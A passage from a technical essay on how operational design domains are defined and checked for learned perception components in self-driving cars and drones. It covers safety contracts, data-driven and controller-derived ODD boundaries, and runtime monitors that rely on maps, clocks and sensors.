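Verifiers use claims of this kind in assume-guarantee contracts. A contract has an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*, and a component satisfies it if *G* holds whenever *A* does. For the pedestrian detector, *A* is "current conditions are inside the ODD" and *G* is "*P* implies *S*", or one of the weaker claims.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains how such a contract fits into a proof. It splits the system into a conventional part, made up of the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, and a perception part, made up of the sensor and the network. The proof then has two steps:

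1. Show that the conventional part is safe if the perception part behaves as assumed.
2. Show that the perception part does behave as assumed.

The first step is ordinary verification, like the proof about the invented car's brakes. The second step depends on the ODD. If the perception part behaves as assumed only inside the ODD, we can conclude only that the whole system is safe inside the ODD.

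Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement. *Pacti* (2023), a software tool for manipulating contracts, takes the requirement for a whole self-driving vehicle and the contract of its controller, and derives what the object detector must deliver. In its example, this is a minimum detection rate for each class of object.

When the car leaves the ODD, the detector satisfies its contract whatever it does, because in logic an implication with a false "if" part is true. A detector with a daylight contract could miss every pedestrian at midnight or work perfectly, and it would satisfy the contract in either case. The contract and the proof built on it therefore give no information about how the detector performs outside the ODD.

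Li and colleagues' survey gives the general rule that a guarantee proved about a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions hold where the system operates. Researchers write down few assumptions about perception relative to how much depends on it. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5% of the labels the survey gives to assumptions, while modelling accounts for 53.8%.

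A contract can also fail because it was never true of the detector. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method that uses a contract in reverse while the car is driving. From each output of the vision system, the method works out which true states could have produced it, then chooses an action suited to the riskiest one. In 45 simulated runs where a car-following system had become unsafe, the method restored safety in 33. The researchers suggest that in the other 12, the vision system's actual errors may have fallen outside the contract they had learned from data.

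### What ScenicProver assumes, tests and proves

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines assumptions, tests and proofs into one safety argument and records which of these support each part. The main case study is a simulated emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. Radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three estimates.

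| Part | Basis | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Assumed | Distance correct to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide |
| Laser | Assumed | Distance correct to within 0.1 m in weather without rain or snow |
| Speedometer | Assumed | Speed exactly correct |
| Brakes | Assumed | Full braking slows the car by a set amount, with a probability of at least 99% |
| Median filter | Proved | The output is the middle value of the three distances |
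| Safety filter | Proved | The car brakes fully whenever the measured distance is below a threshold |
| Perception in the remaining scenes | Tested | Distance correct to within 0.1 m |

The proofs are in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. One of them shows that the median is accurate whenever both the radar and the laser are. If two of three numbers lie within 0.1 metres of the truth, the middle one does too, whatever the third is. The camera, which stands for the learned component, has no guarantee, so the proof relies on the other two sensors to outvote it.

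The proof covers the 35% of scenes where the car ahead is wide enough and the weather is clear. The tool runs all its tests on the other 65%. In eight hours of simulation, the estimated distance stayed accurate in 3,446 runs and not in 197, which gives a success rate of at least 93.34% with 99.9% confidence. Including the proved scenes raises this lower bound to 95.59%. The brakes may fail in up to 1% of cases, and in the worst case these never coincide with the perception failures, so the tool subtracts the full 1%. The final lower bound is 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without splitting the scenes gave 91.55%.

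If the distance is always accurate in the proved scenes, a test over all scenes should fail less often than a test over the hard ones alone. The hard scenes failed 5.4% of the time, so the overall rate should be about 0.65 × 5.4% = 3.5%. It was 6.1% (220 failures in 3,594 runs), and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps the simulated radar and laser sometimes exceeded their assumed limits, or the two tests differed in some other way. If the assumed limits are wrong, 94.59% is too high, and the computer-checked proofs can't reveal the error because they take the limits as given.

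The comparison is cleaner in the second case, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, because no run failed in either test. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is then 0.001^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of successful runs. Testing everything gave 1,752 successes and a bound of 99.61%. With the split, 53% of scenes needed no simulation, so the tool could count 3,718 successes after simulating only 1,738 of them, and the bound rose to 99.81%.

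The bound for the hard scenes alone, 99.60%, is the useful one for someone about to fly in strong wind. The unsplit test would have included only about 820 hard scenes, enough for a bound of about 99.2%. Concentrating the tests on hard scenes therefore improved the evidence where it was weakest, though by less than one would expect from the number of counted successes.

*ScenicProver* establishes that, if the assumptions hold, the distance is always right within the rated conditions of both the radar and the laser. Its final percentage is an average over a chosen mix of scenes, so performance on a narrow car in snow could be much worse.

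All of this applies only to simulated systems, as Vin and colleagues state. The "camera" in the braking example outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, without using images or a neural network. The case study is therefore good evidence about how to combine different kinds of support, but not about how well a real detector works. The simulator also supplies the tool with the weather and the width of the car ahead, which a real car would have to determine on its own.

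### Inside the ODD but unlike the training data

Pai distinguishes "in-ODD" inputs from "in-distribution" inputs. An input is in-ODD if the component is supposed to handle it. It is in-distribution if it also fits the pattern of inputs and correct answers that the engineers worked with when developing the component.

The invented car's ODD requires the sun to be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. If the engineers trained the detector only on images with the sun above 30 degrees, an image with the sun at 20 degrees is in-ODD but out-of-distribution. An image of snow could be in-distribution but outside the ODD, if the training data includes plenty of snow but the manufacturer has excluded snow from the ODD, perhaps because of the brakes.

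A distribution can also change without any single image being unusual. On the early-evening shift, each low-sun image might look just like those in the test data, but there are 20 times as many of them. A claim about every condition still holds because it doesn't depend on the mix of conditions, but a claim about the average no longer does. A manufacturer that claims only a low average therefore has to monitor how often each condition occurs, as well as whether the car is inside its ODD.

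Pai wants the surrounding system to ensure that the component receives only inputs that are both in-ODD and in-distribution. He also wants engineers to consider how long the distribution will stay stable, since a failure rate measured this year may not hold in later years. He thinks failures on abnormal inputs mostly happen because the ODD and its input distribution are inadequately defined, so engineers should include abnormal inputs in the definition. That's reasonable, but it makes an ODD much harder to write than a list of permitted weather conditions.

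### A claim that cannot fail

The easiest way to make the claim true is to define the ODD as "wherever perception works". Let *W* be the working region, the set of conditions in which the miss rate is at most ε. The claim that the miss rate is low in every condition in the ODD means that the ODD lies within *W*. If the ODD is *W* by definition, the claim becomes "*W* lies within *W*", which is true of any detector, even one that always outputs "false" and so has an empty working region.

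A condition such as "adequate lighting" or "sufficient visibility for the camera" comes close to making the claim empty, because if the car hits someone in glare, the manufacturer can reply that the lighting was evidently not adequate. J3016 gives the example of a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. The claim about that feature can turn out false if "clearly visible" means that a surveyor can see the paint from a stated distance, but it is empty if the phrase means that the feature's camera detects the lines.

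Li and colleagues' survey defines an assumption as a statement that is both falsifiable and satisfiable. It excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing would count as violating them. The satisfiability requirement rules out the opposite fault, an ODD so narrow that no real situation falls inside it. The strict reading of the invented car's table comes close to this because it excluded every street with a pedestrian. "*P* implies *S*" would then hold throughout the ODD only because *P* would never be true there.

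Philosophers faced the same problem when trying to explain how symbols in the mind get their meaning. According to the overview *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state represents an object if the probability of the object, given the state, is 1. But then a state could never be mistaken. If a cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse", the thought would have to mean "horse or cow in the dark". One repair is to say that a symbol means whatever causes it under normal or optimal conditions, so that it can be wrong under other conditions. Jerry Fodor objected that the theory must then specify those conditions without mentioning meaning or success. If "optimal" just means "such that only horses cause the thought 'horse'", the theory is circular. Engineers have an easier task because they already know what "pedestrian ahead" is supposed to mean, but they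 too must describe the conditions without referring to the detector's success.

Engineers can still use the detector's performance to choose the limits, as long as they state the limits in other terms. In their landing study, Li and colleagues removed environments in which the vision system did badly and described the rest by the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Anyone can pick a new combination of brightness and angle, check which side of the boundary it falls on and see whether the aircraft lands safely. All 30 simulated landings inside the boundary met the safety requirement, and 8 of 10 outside it did not. A failure inside the boundary would have contradicted the claim that the system meets the requirement there. The two successful landings outside suggest that the boundary excludes some conditions in which the system works.

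## How the boundary is drawn, and why it can miss the region where perception works

The boundary in the landing study left out some conditions in which the aircraft landed safely. A boundary can also make the more dangerous error of including conditions where perception fails. Which error is more likely depends on whether engineers draw the boundary from an expert's list of conditions, from recorded data, or from the accuracy that the controller needs.

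### Inside, outside, working and failing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) picture the ODD as a region of the world and the model as an approximation that covers only part of that region. Missing or faulty data leave the rest uncovered. The model also has holes that result from how it learned.

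Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images may fall in the uncovered part. A sign falls in a hole if the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model happens not to recognise it.

Hodge and colleagues give an example of conditions outside the ODD in which the model works, though their diagram has no region for such conditions. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should do just as well under black ones, because ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. If its ODD specifies white ceilings, a building with black ceilings is outside the ODD but inside the region where the model works.

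This gives four combinations, here for the invented car:

| | Detector works | Detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Dry street at noon | Wet street at noon, with sunlight reflected into the camera |
| Outside the ODD | Low sun behind the car | Low sun ahead of the car |

A detector failure inside the ODD can kill people, because the safety proof assumes that the detector's reports are correct there. If the detector also works in conditions outside the ODD, the manufacturer loses some service it could have offered.

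A manufacturer can always eliminate the second problem by shrinking the ODD. Hodge and colleagues report that when safety engineers find areas that the data covers weakly, they either do this or refine the requirements. Shrinking the ODD makes the claim about the detector more accurate but doesn't improve the detector, and the car now has to recognize when it enters the conditions that the engineers removed.

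### Experts list the conditions

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, so the sample is fairly narrow. ODDs came up in all seven group interviews.

The practitioners found it hard to write requirements for perception in advance. They relied on ODDs and scenarios, which describe particular situations within an ODD. One practitioner expected to begin with "some rough set of requirements" and learn from road tests how the vehicle should behave.

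Teams then use an expert's list of conditions to decide what data to collect. One engineer explained that if a model does badly at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. This works for conditions that somebody has listed and that the team can find, but the same engineer said that even images with animals in them are hard to collect.

Another participant asked how anyone would define coverage for child pedestrians. Testers could divide the cases by the child's size in the image or by the surroundings, and they would also need enough variety among the children. Each choice would reveal some gaps in coverage but miss others.

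A third problem is human labeling error. One interviewee suspected that people mark pedestrians less accurately in images taken on rainy nights than in those taken by day. Engineers measure the detector against these labels, so their evidence may be worst for the conditions where they need to decide on a limit.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason why such lists stay uncertain. Public traffic is an open world, in which almost anything can happen. Defining an ODD is an attempt to turn it into a closed world by stating assumptions, any of which may be false. A smaller ODD reduces that risk, while a larger one can make the number of possible scenarios explode. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a vehicle has to assess how close it is to its limits and how likely it is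 to cross them.

A list alone can't show either kind of mismatch. Tests can show that the detector fails under some of the listed conditions, but testers usually organise their tests by the same list. They have little reason to test under other conditions, so they rarely learn which ones they have excluded unnecessarily.

### The domain the model has learned

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that expert lists have a deeper problem than missing entries. A description of the operating conditions works well for an ordinary physical component. Engineers build the part for a certain temperature range, a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the conditions much as the designers did. A learned model does not understand the conditions this way. Its domain consists of arrays of numbers, which Ryan and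 McDermid consider fundamentally different from a human description of roads and weather.

Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled as a bus. Nothing about the weather, the light or the road explains the mistake. An expert could add "no murals" to the ODD, but only after seeing the error, and the next error might involve something else. Ryan and McDermid expect that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give false confidence.

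The boundary can also be too narrow. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions difficult for people, such as fog or rain, are equally difficult for a model. An expert who excludes rain because people see badly in it may exclude conditions in which the detector works.

They propose designing the model from the human description, then examining the model to find its actual domain. Engineers would compare the two for gaps and use the refined description in the safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and they had no better way to deal with it, because retraining can change the domain and force them to redo part of the analysis.

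This is the right target, since interrogation could in principle expose failures inside the ODD and successes outside it. But somebody has to translate what the model has learned into terms a safety engineer can use, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Their claim of a fundamental difference may also be a little too strong. Images depend on the physical scene, so a model's failures correspond to some set of physical conditions, though that set may not have the short description an ODD needs.

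### A boundary computed from recorded data

Another approach computes the boundary from records of operation instead of using the expert's list of limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at DLR. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the ODD attributes, such as speed and altitude.

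The simplest boundary would be the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. But real conditions often leave holes. If an aircraft has flown fast at high altitude and slowly at low altitude, the hull also includes intermediate combinations that it may never have flown. The DLR method follows the points more closely:

1. Engineers sort the records into those inside the ODD and those known to be outside. They set aside some of the inside records for calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
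2. Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor point *x*ᵢ, with a local affinity αᵢ(*x*) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. With a single attribute, αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²/2*w*ᵢ²), where *w*ᵢ is the width.
3. The software sets each width from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels (the bell-shaped curves from step 2), while isolated anchors get narrow ones. This is deliberately cautious, since one isolated record is weak evidence about the conditions around it.
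4. It combines the local values into a total affinity, α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)), which is high if *x* is close to at least one anchor or moderately close to several.
5. It checks that no known outside point has an affinity above a limit ξ. If one does, the software finds the kernel that contributes most there, shrinks it and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process ends.
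6. It uses the calibration records to set a threshold ζ, which must be higher than ξ. A condition is inside the ODD if α(*x*) ≥ ζ.

Suppose the only attribute is the height of the sun, and the invented car has two anchor records, at 30 and 40 degrees. The method's formula gives both kernels a width of about 5 degrees. At 35 degrees, each anchor contributes exp(−25/50) = 0.61, so the total affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85. At 20 degrees, the total is 0.14. Two records leave none for calibration, so this example uses a threshold of ζ = 0.5, which puts 35 degrees inside the boundary and 20 degrees outside.

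Now suppose the engineers know that 25 degrees should be outside, and they set ξ at 0.1. The current affinity there is 0.61, mostly because of the anchor at 30 degrees. Halving the squared width of that anchor's kernel three times lowers the affinity to 0.37, then 0.14, then 0.03, which meets the limit. The narrower kernel also lowers the affinity at 27 degrees from 0.84 to 0.26, so 27 degrees is now outside too, although nobody has recorded anything there.

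### The collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They had 622,110 anchor points for the system's vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal component. Each point was a list of quantities such as the height difference between two aircraft, so the test involved no camera images. Earlier research had defined an ODD for each component, which they could compare with the computed boundary.

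They set the threshold so that at most 10% of future records like the calibration records should fall outside the boundary. They then drew a million test points for each component. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical component's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal component's, mainly because the records contained no states from large parts of either domain.

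This result is quite useful to a safety engineer, even though it looks poor. The rejected points are conditions in which the manufacturer claims the system works but has little or no nearby data, and they correspond to the uncovered part of the ODD in the York survey. The method can therefore show where the system might fail inside an expert's ODD, though someone still has to test whether it does.

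In another test, the team removed all records of aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from this region, and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. When the team also supplied records from the region as known outside points, the kernel method's rate fell to 0.55%.

The threshold matters a lot when there are many attributes. In an artificial example with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 let in 86% of the test points that should have been excluded. Calibration largely fixed this in a similar test, but its formal guarantee limits only the share of good conditions that the method wrongly excludes. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of bad conditions that get in.

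Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their boundary encloses conditions where data is dense, whether or not operation there is safe. If the invented car has driven into low sun every evening for a year, the method will put low sun inside the ODD, however many pedestrians the detector missed. It will also exclude conditions that nobody has recorded, even if the detector would work perfectly in them.

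Engineers could try to bring the boundary closer to the working region by labelling every record in which the detector failed as a known outside point. This helps when failures and successes have different attribute values. If a failure and a success have the same values, the same point is both an anchor and an outside point, which the method forbids. Christensen and colleagues leave it to the people who manage the data to resolve such conflicts beforehand. Deleting one of the conflicting records would discard good evidence that an attribute is missing.

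### A boundary derived from what the controller needs

Neither a list nor a kernel accounts for how accurate the perception module has to be, which depends on the rest of the system. At 10 metres per second, the invented car needs 15 metres to stop, so it hits the person if glare hides her until she is 10 metres away. At 5 metres per second it needs only 5 metres, so it stops in time despite the same glare. The car's working region is therefore larger at the lower speed, even though the detector hasn't changed.

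Perception contracts build this dependence into the boundary by specifying a set of allowed outputs for each true state. The module's real outputs have to stay within the set (*conformance*), and every output in the set has to keep the whole system safe (*correctness*). A very loose contract is easy to conform to but may allow errors that crash the aircraft, while a very tight one would keep the aircraft safe but exclude some of the module's real outputs.

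Li and colleagues look for a set of environments in which one contract can meet both conditions. Their simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, so an error that is harmless at the start can be too large near touchdown.

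The search begins with a wide range of environments and one "nominal" environment in which the aircraft is known to be able to land:

1. Sample positions and environments, run the vision system on each, and fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of its outputs. The target for the landing was 90%.
2. Compute every position the aircraft could reach if the vision system gave any output that the contract allows.
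3. If all these positions stay within the boxes, stop and return the environments as safe. If at some moment they all lie outside, return a counterexample.
4. If only some lie outside, split the starting positions into smaller groups and remove environments in which the estimated position is far from the true one. Then fit a new contract and repeat.

The algorithm needed 12 rounds for aircraft that started at heights between 118 and 122 metres. When Li and colleagues widened the range to between 100 and 140 metres, the algorithm found a combination of starting positions and lighting from which all 30 simulated landings broke the requirement. The boundary therefore depends on the whole control loop, including where the aircraft begins its approach.

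They repeated the exercise with a simulated drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. All 20 test flights inside the computed boundary succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. Together with the landing results, this is decent evidence that the method finds a boundary close to the real one, at least in simulation. But the conformance target for the drone was only 70%, so the mathematical proof behind this boundary is far from covering everything the vision system does.

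This method can reveal more than the others here. If engineers start from an expert's ODD, the environments that the algorithm removes may be "inside but failing". It may also keep environments that the expert excluded unnecessarily, if engineers start from a wider range. In a sense the method carries out Ryan and McDermid's interrogation, but it varies only the conditions that a human has chosen.

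For the landing, those conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a later work on the same approach, assumes that experts supply the dominant environmental factors, but says that identifying all of them can be complex. The results also depend on how often each condition occurs in the samples. Li and colleagues list changes in this distribution after deployment as a limitation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses this limitation with a separate step that checks whether the safety guarantee still holds in a particular deployment environment.

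*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a different stand-in for perception, a model that produces observations from the system's true state and a set of latent variables, which are internal quantities with no fixed human label. The verifier bounds what could happen for every permitted value of these variables. This removes the need to list sun and fog separately, but a range of unnamed variables is hard to write into an ODD or to check from a moving car.

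### Why "rain" can hide the cause

In the landing study, the safe level of ambient light depended on the sun's direction, so a boundary that simply required bright ambient light would have excluded some safe conditions and included some unsafe ones. Most environments with ambient light below 0.6 on the simulator's scale were unsafe, while the nominal value of 1.0 was safe when the sun was straight ahead along the runway. But when the sun stood about 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, near-normal ambient light was unsafe because the added glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. Ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 was safe at those angles because the sun made up for the dimness.

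An ODD that specified only ambient light would include some conditions where perception fails and exclude others where it works. Li and colleagues could see this because their other attribute was the angle of the sun. Without it, perception would have sometimes worked and sometimes failed at the same brightness, for no apparent reason.

Rain could mislead engineers in the same way. Suppose the invented module misses one person in a thousand in normal conditions and one in five when another vehicle throws up spray. Suppose also that rain itself makes no difference. Engineers test the module on 12,150 images, each with a person in range, and get these results:

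| | Without spray | With spray | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 10 misses in 10,000 | 10 misses in 50 | 0.2% |
| Rain | 2 misses in 2,000 | 20 misses in 100 | 1.0% |

If the engineers record only rainfall, they see only the last column, where rain appears to make the module five times worse, so they exclude rain from the ODD. This removes 2,000 images in which the module works as well as it ever does. It also leaves 50 images inside the ODD in which the module misses one person in five. These might come from the minutes after a shower, when lorries still throw up water from the road. Some images fall into each of the four combinations of inside or outside the ODD and inside or outside the working region, and rain is a poor attribute for separating the images where the module works from those where it doesn't.

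A kernel boundary based on rainfall and the height of the sun wouldn't exclude images with spray after a shower. Such an image has zero rainfall and an ordinary sun height, so it lies among thousands of dry anchor points and has an affinity close to 1. A contract that has to contain 90% of the module's outputs might not reveal the problem either. Spray affects only 0.5% of the images without rain, so the contract could meet its target even if every output in spray lay outside it.

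The engineers have a better chance of finding the cause if they start from the failures. Spray appears in 1 in 200 of the images without rain, but in half of the 20 misses among them. Someone looking through those 20 images would probably notice the spray. This is a modest version of interrogating the model, and it works here because a person can recognise what the failures have in common. For the street art that the detector labelled as a bus, the common factor might be much harder to name.

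The engineers also have to decide when to stop adding attributes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes in detail the conditions that automatic trains meet, gives each combination a probability, and uses a "uniformity hypothesis" to decide when to stop dividing the conditions. In software testing, this usually means assuming that a system behaves the same way in every case within a class. That assumption is false for the class "no rain" here, since the miss rate within it is 0.1% without spray and 20% with it.

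Even a precisely measured attribute may be a poor guide to the miss rate. An engineer in Habibullah and colleagues' study said a team can set objective, measurable requirements for image sharpness, but their effect on a learning algorithm's performance is "not at all linear". A team could therefore specify a sharpness limit exactly and still set it at the wrong value.

Replacing "rain" with "spray" would bring the invented car's ODD closer to the region where its perception works, but it would also make it harder to check whether the car is inside its ODD. A windscreen sensor can measure rain independently of the pedestrian detector, but the obvious instrument for detecting spray is the camera that the spray is obscuring.

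## Establishing membership from maps, clocks and separate instruments

The invented car could check all six attributes in its ODD without its camera, using a map, a clock and a few instruments, most of which work just as well in glare. Some of these sources are much better than others, and the attributes that are easiest to check aren't always the ones that determine whether the detector works.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses an "ability graph" for automated valet parking, a diagram that connects each ability the vehicle needs with the conditions that could affect it. For detecting obstacles, these are the traffic structure and infrastructure, the weather, the angle of the sun and the level of illumination. A car can calculate the sun's angle almost perfectly and look up most of the infrastructure, but weather and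 illumination are harder to determine.

| Attribute of the invented car's ODD | Separate source | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped city streets | Satellite position and a stored map | Signals reflected off buildings, or an old map |
| No roadworks | Messages from the road authority | Works that nobody reported |
| Rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour | Windscreen sensor, roadside gauge or weather radar | A shower that misses the gauge |
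| Sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon | Clock and position | A wrong time setting |
| Visibility of at least 200 metres | Roadside visibility meter | Fog between two stations |
| Speed of at most 10 metres per second | Wheel sensors | Wheels that slip or lock |

### Satellite position and a map

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Software then looks up the position on a stored map, which supplies details such as the road type, tunnels and junctions. Under an open sky, an ordinary receiver is usually accurate to within a few metres. In a city centre, the position can be wrong by tens of metres because tall buildings block some signals and delay others by reflecting them. That error may place the car on the wrong one of two parallel streets. In a tunnel there is no signal, so the car has to estimate its position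 from wheel and gyroscope measurements, and the error grows as it drives.

Many automated cars refine their satellite position by matching camera or laser data to the map. This makes the position far more accurate, but also partly dependent on perception. An engineer who wants a check independent of perception could keep the coarse satellite position, which is usually accurate enough to show whether the car is in the right district.

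The map can be out of date even when the receiver and the lookup work. If a crew closed a lane this morning and the last survey was in spring, the car gets a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

A map can also be used to infer a condition that no instrument measures. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe flight tests of DLR's drone, which looks for people on a landing site. They kept the drone inside four overlapping geofences (virtual boundaries) on an airfield, where they could assume a uniform background, without the mix of grass, streets and houses that would have made detection harder. The geofences made a change in the background unlikely, but nothing on board checked for one, so a lorry parked inside them would have made the assumption false without setting off an alarm.

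### The clock

The car doesn't need a light sensor to find the height of the sun. If φ is the car's latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and *H* is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon, the sun's height *h* follows from

sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

Suppose the car's city lies at 52 degrees north. On the longest day of the year, the sun climbs to 61 degrees and drops below the car's 15-degree limit about 6 hours and 20 minutes after solar noon. On the shortest day it reaches only 14.6 degrees, and for about three weeks around that date the car is outside its ODD all day. The operator could print the permitted hours years in advance.

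The most common error is probably a wrong time setting. At this latitude, a clock that is an hour slow because it missed the change to summer time can put the evening sun up to 9 degrees too high, for example at 15 degrees instead of 6. Satellite receivers also supply accurate time, so this error is avoidable.

The sun's compass direction *A* follows from the same quantities. If the car's heading is ψ and its camera points straight ahead, the angle θ between the camera's axis and the sun satisfies cos θ = cos *h* cos(*A* − ψ). With the sun 5 degrees up and 10 degrees to one side of the road, θ is about 11 degrees. For a car driving the other way, it is about 169 degrees. The engineers could therefore replace the limit on the sun's height with a limit on θ and stop excluding evening journeys with the sun behind the car.

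None of these calculations accounts for clouds, buildings or reflections. When thick cloud hides a low sun, there is no glare, but the car stops anyway. Reflections are the dangerous case, because sunlight off a glass tower can blind the camera from the front while the calculation puts the sun high above the car.

### Instruments on the car

Wheel sensors count rotations and multiply by the tyre's circumference. A worn tyre is slightly smaller, so it turns more often per kilometre and the car slightly overestimates its speed, which is the safe direction for an error. Locked wheels are worse because they give a reading of zero while the car slides. Comparing the reading with the satellite speed would reveal the error.

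A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle that reflects it back inside the glass. Drops on the outside let some of the light escape. The sensor measures water on one small patch of glass, which depends on the car's speed and the last wiper stroke as well as the rain. It controls wipers well, but converting its signal into rainfall in millimetres per hour takes careful calibration.

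Thermometers on cars usually measure the air, and on a clear night the road can freeze while the air is still above 0°C. Some infrared instruments point at the road and distinguish dry, wet and icy surfaces by the wavelengths that water and ice absorb. Such an instrument would add the road-surface row that the invented car's table lacks, at least for the patch under the beam.

Any of these instruments can break. Torens and colleagues, who studied how to translate an ODD into a monitor, conclude that if no sensor can determine an attribute, the aircraft cannot establish membership and cannot safely use the learned component. That rule is right, but it makes the component unavailable more often. If six sources fail independently and each works 99% of the time, all six work only about 94% of the time. The car would have to behave as if it had left its ODD the other 6% of the time, usually in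 good conditions.

### Roadside stations and weather services

Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft may have to rely on external weather data instead of judging for itself how heavy the rain is. Road authorities and weather services already collect much of this data, but at a different scale from the one a car needs.

A roadside visibility meter sends a beam through a small volume of air and measures how much light the droplets scatter. Its reading is good for that spot but doesn't cover a foggy dip two kilometres away. Weather radar covers the whole city but measures rain above the ground. It also typically updates every few minutes, and the invented car drives three kilometres in five minutes.

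The instrument may also be unable to measure what the ODD specifies. The invented car's limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour, averaged over one minute. Many rain gauges use a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 millimetres. At 2.5 millimetres per hour, the bucket tips about once every five minutes, which is too rarely to give a one-minute average. The engineers would have to choose another gauge or a longer averaging period, and with a longer period, short downpours would count as within the limit.

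The European project TM4CAD (Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving), funded by the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), proposed that road operators and vehicles share the current values of ODD attributes. A vehicle would then get a warning before it reaches conditions it can't handle. Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* that safe automated driving requires this exchange.

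It makes sense for the road operator to share measurements rather than judge whether each vehicle is within its ODD, because then it doesn't need to know any vehicle's ODD. If it reports that visibility is 150 metres, each vehicle can compare that with its own limit. The invented car would have to stop, while a car with a limit of 100 metres could continue.

A CEDR project report sets out what the messages should contain, how quickly they should arrive and how good they should be. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on motorways in three scenarios: a dissolving traffic jam, an area of bad weather and a roadworks zone. According to slides from TM4CAD (2023), bad weather, congestion, roadworks and tunnels are "only a small part of situations" (translated from Finnish), and the key question is how reliable the attribute data is, which raises questions of liability.

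Reliability is hard partly because a missing message is ambiguous. If the car receives no message about roadworks, there may be none, the crew may not have reported them, or the connection may have dropped. A road operator could deal with dropped connections by regularly sending an explicit "no roadworks" message that expires after a few minutes. ISO (2025) has published a specification for combining live road events with map databases, with fields for the origin, updating and quality of the data. These would let a car reject an old message, but they wouldn't help if a crew never reported its work.

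### From a list of limits to a running monitor

For DLR's drone, Torens and colleagues' program automatically turns the ODD's limits into RTLola triggers, but someone still has to match each ODD attribute to a field in the aircraft's log by hand, and the attribute and the field may not mean the same thing. For example, the ODD specifies an altitude of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, whereas the log records millimetres above sea level. The published monitor therefore checks for values below 200 or above 230 metres, which implies ground at 180 metres. It also has warning limits 5 metres inside the boundary.

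A fixed offset works only over flat ground. If the ground rises by 15 metres along the route, the monitor accepts a reading of 200 metres even though the drone is only 5 metres above the ground. The flight tests avoided this by subtracting the elevation on a terrain map from the satellite altitude, so even the altitude measurement depends on a map.

In those tests, which took place in October 2022, the monitor also checked speed, camera angle and the geofences. It calculated the camera angle from the tilt of the aircraft, so a camera that had worked loose in its mount would still have seemed level. The team made twelve flights, all but the first of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. They then labelled a random 587 of these by hand:

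| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins the detector found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of its detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

This is quite good evidence that a few simple measurements can separate conditions in which a detector works well from those in which it doesn't. But the team deliberately flew as high as 80 metres and tilted the camera by 45 degrees, so the excluded images include very clear violations, and the test provides little evidence about conditions just outside the limits. Within the limits, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins. The weather was also easy for the monitor to check, because the team had restricted the operation to daylight and good weather in advance.

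### TaxiNet and the runway

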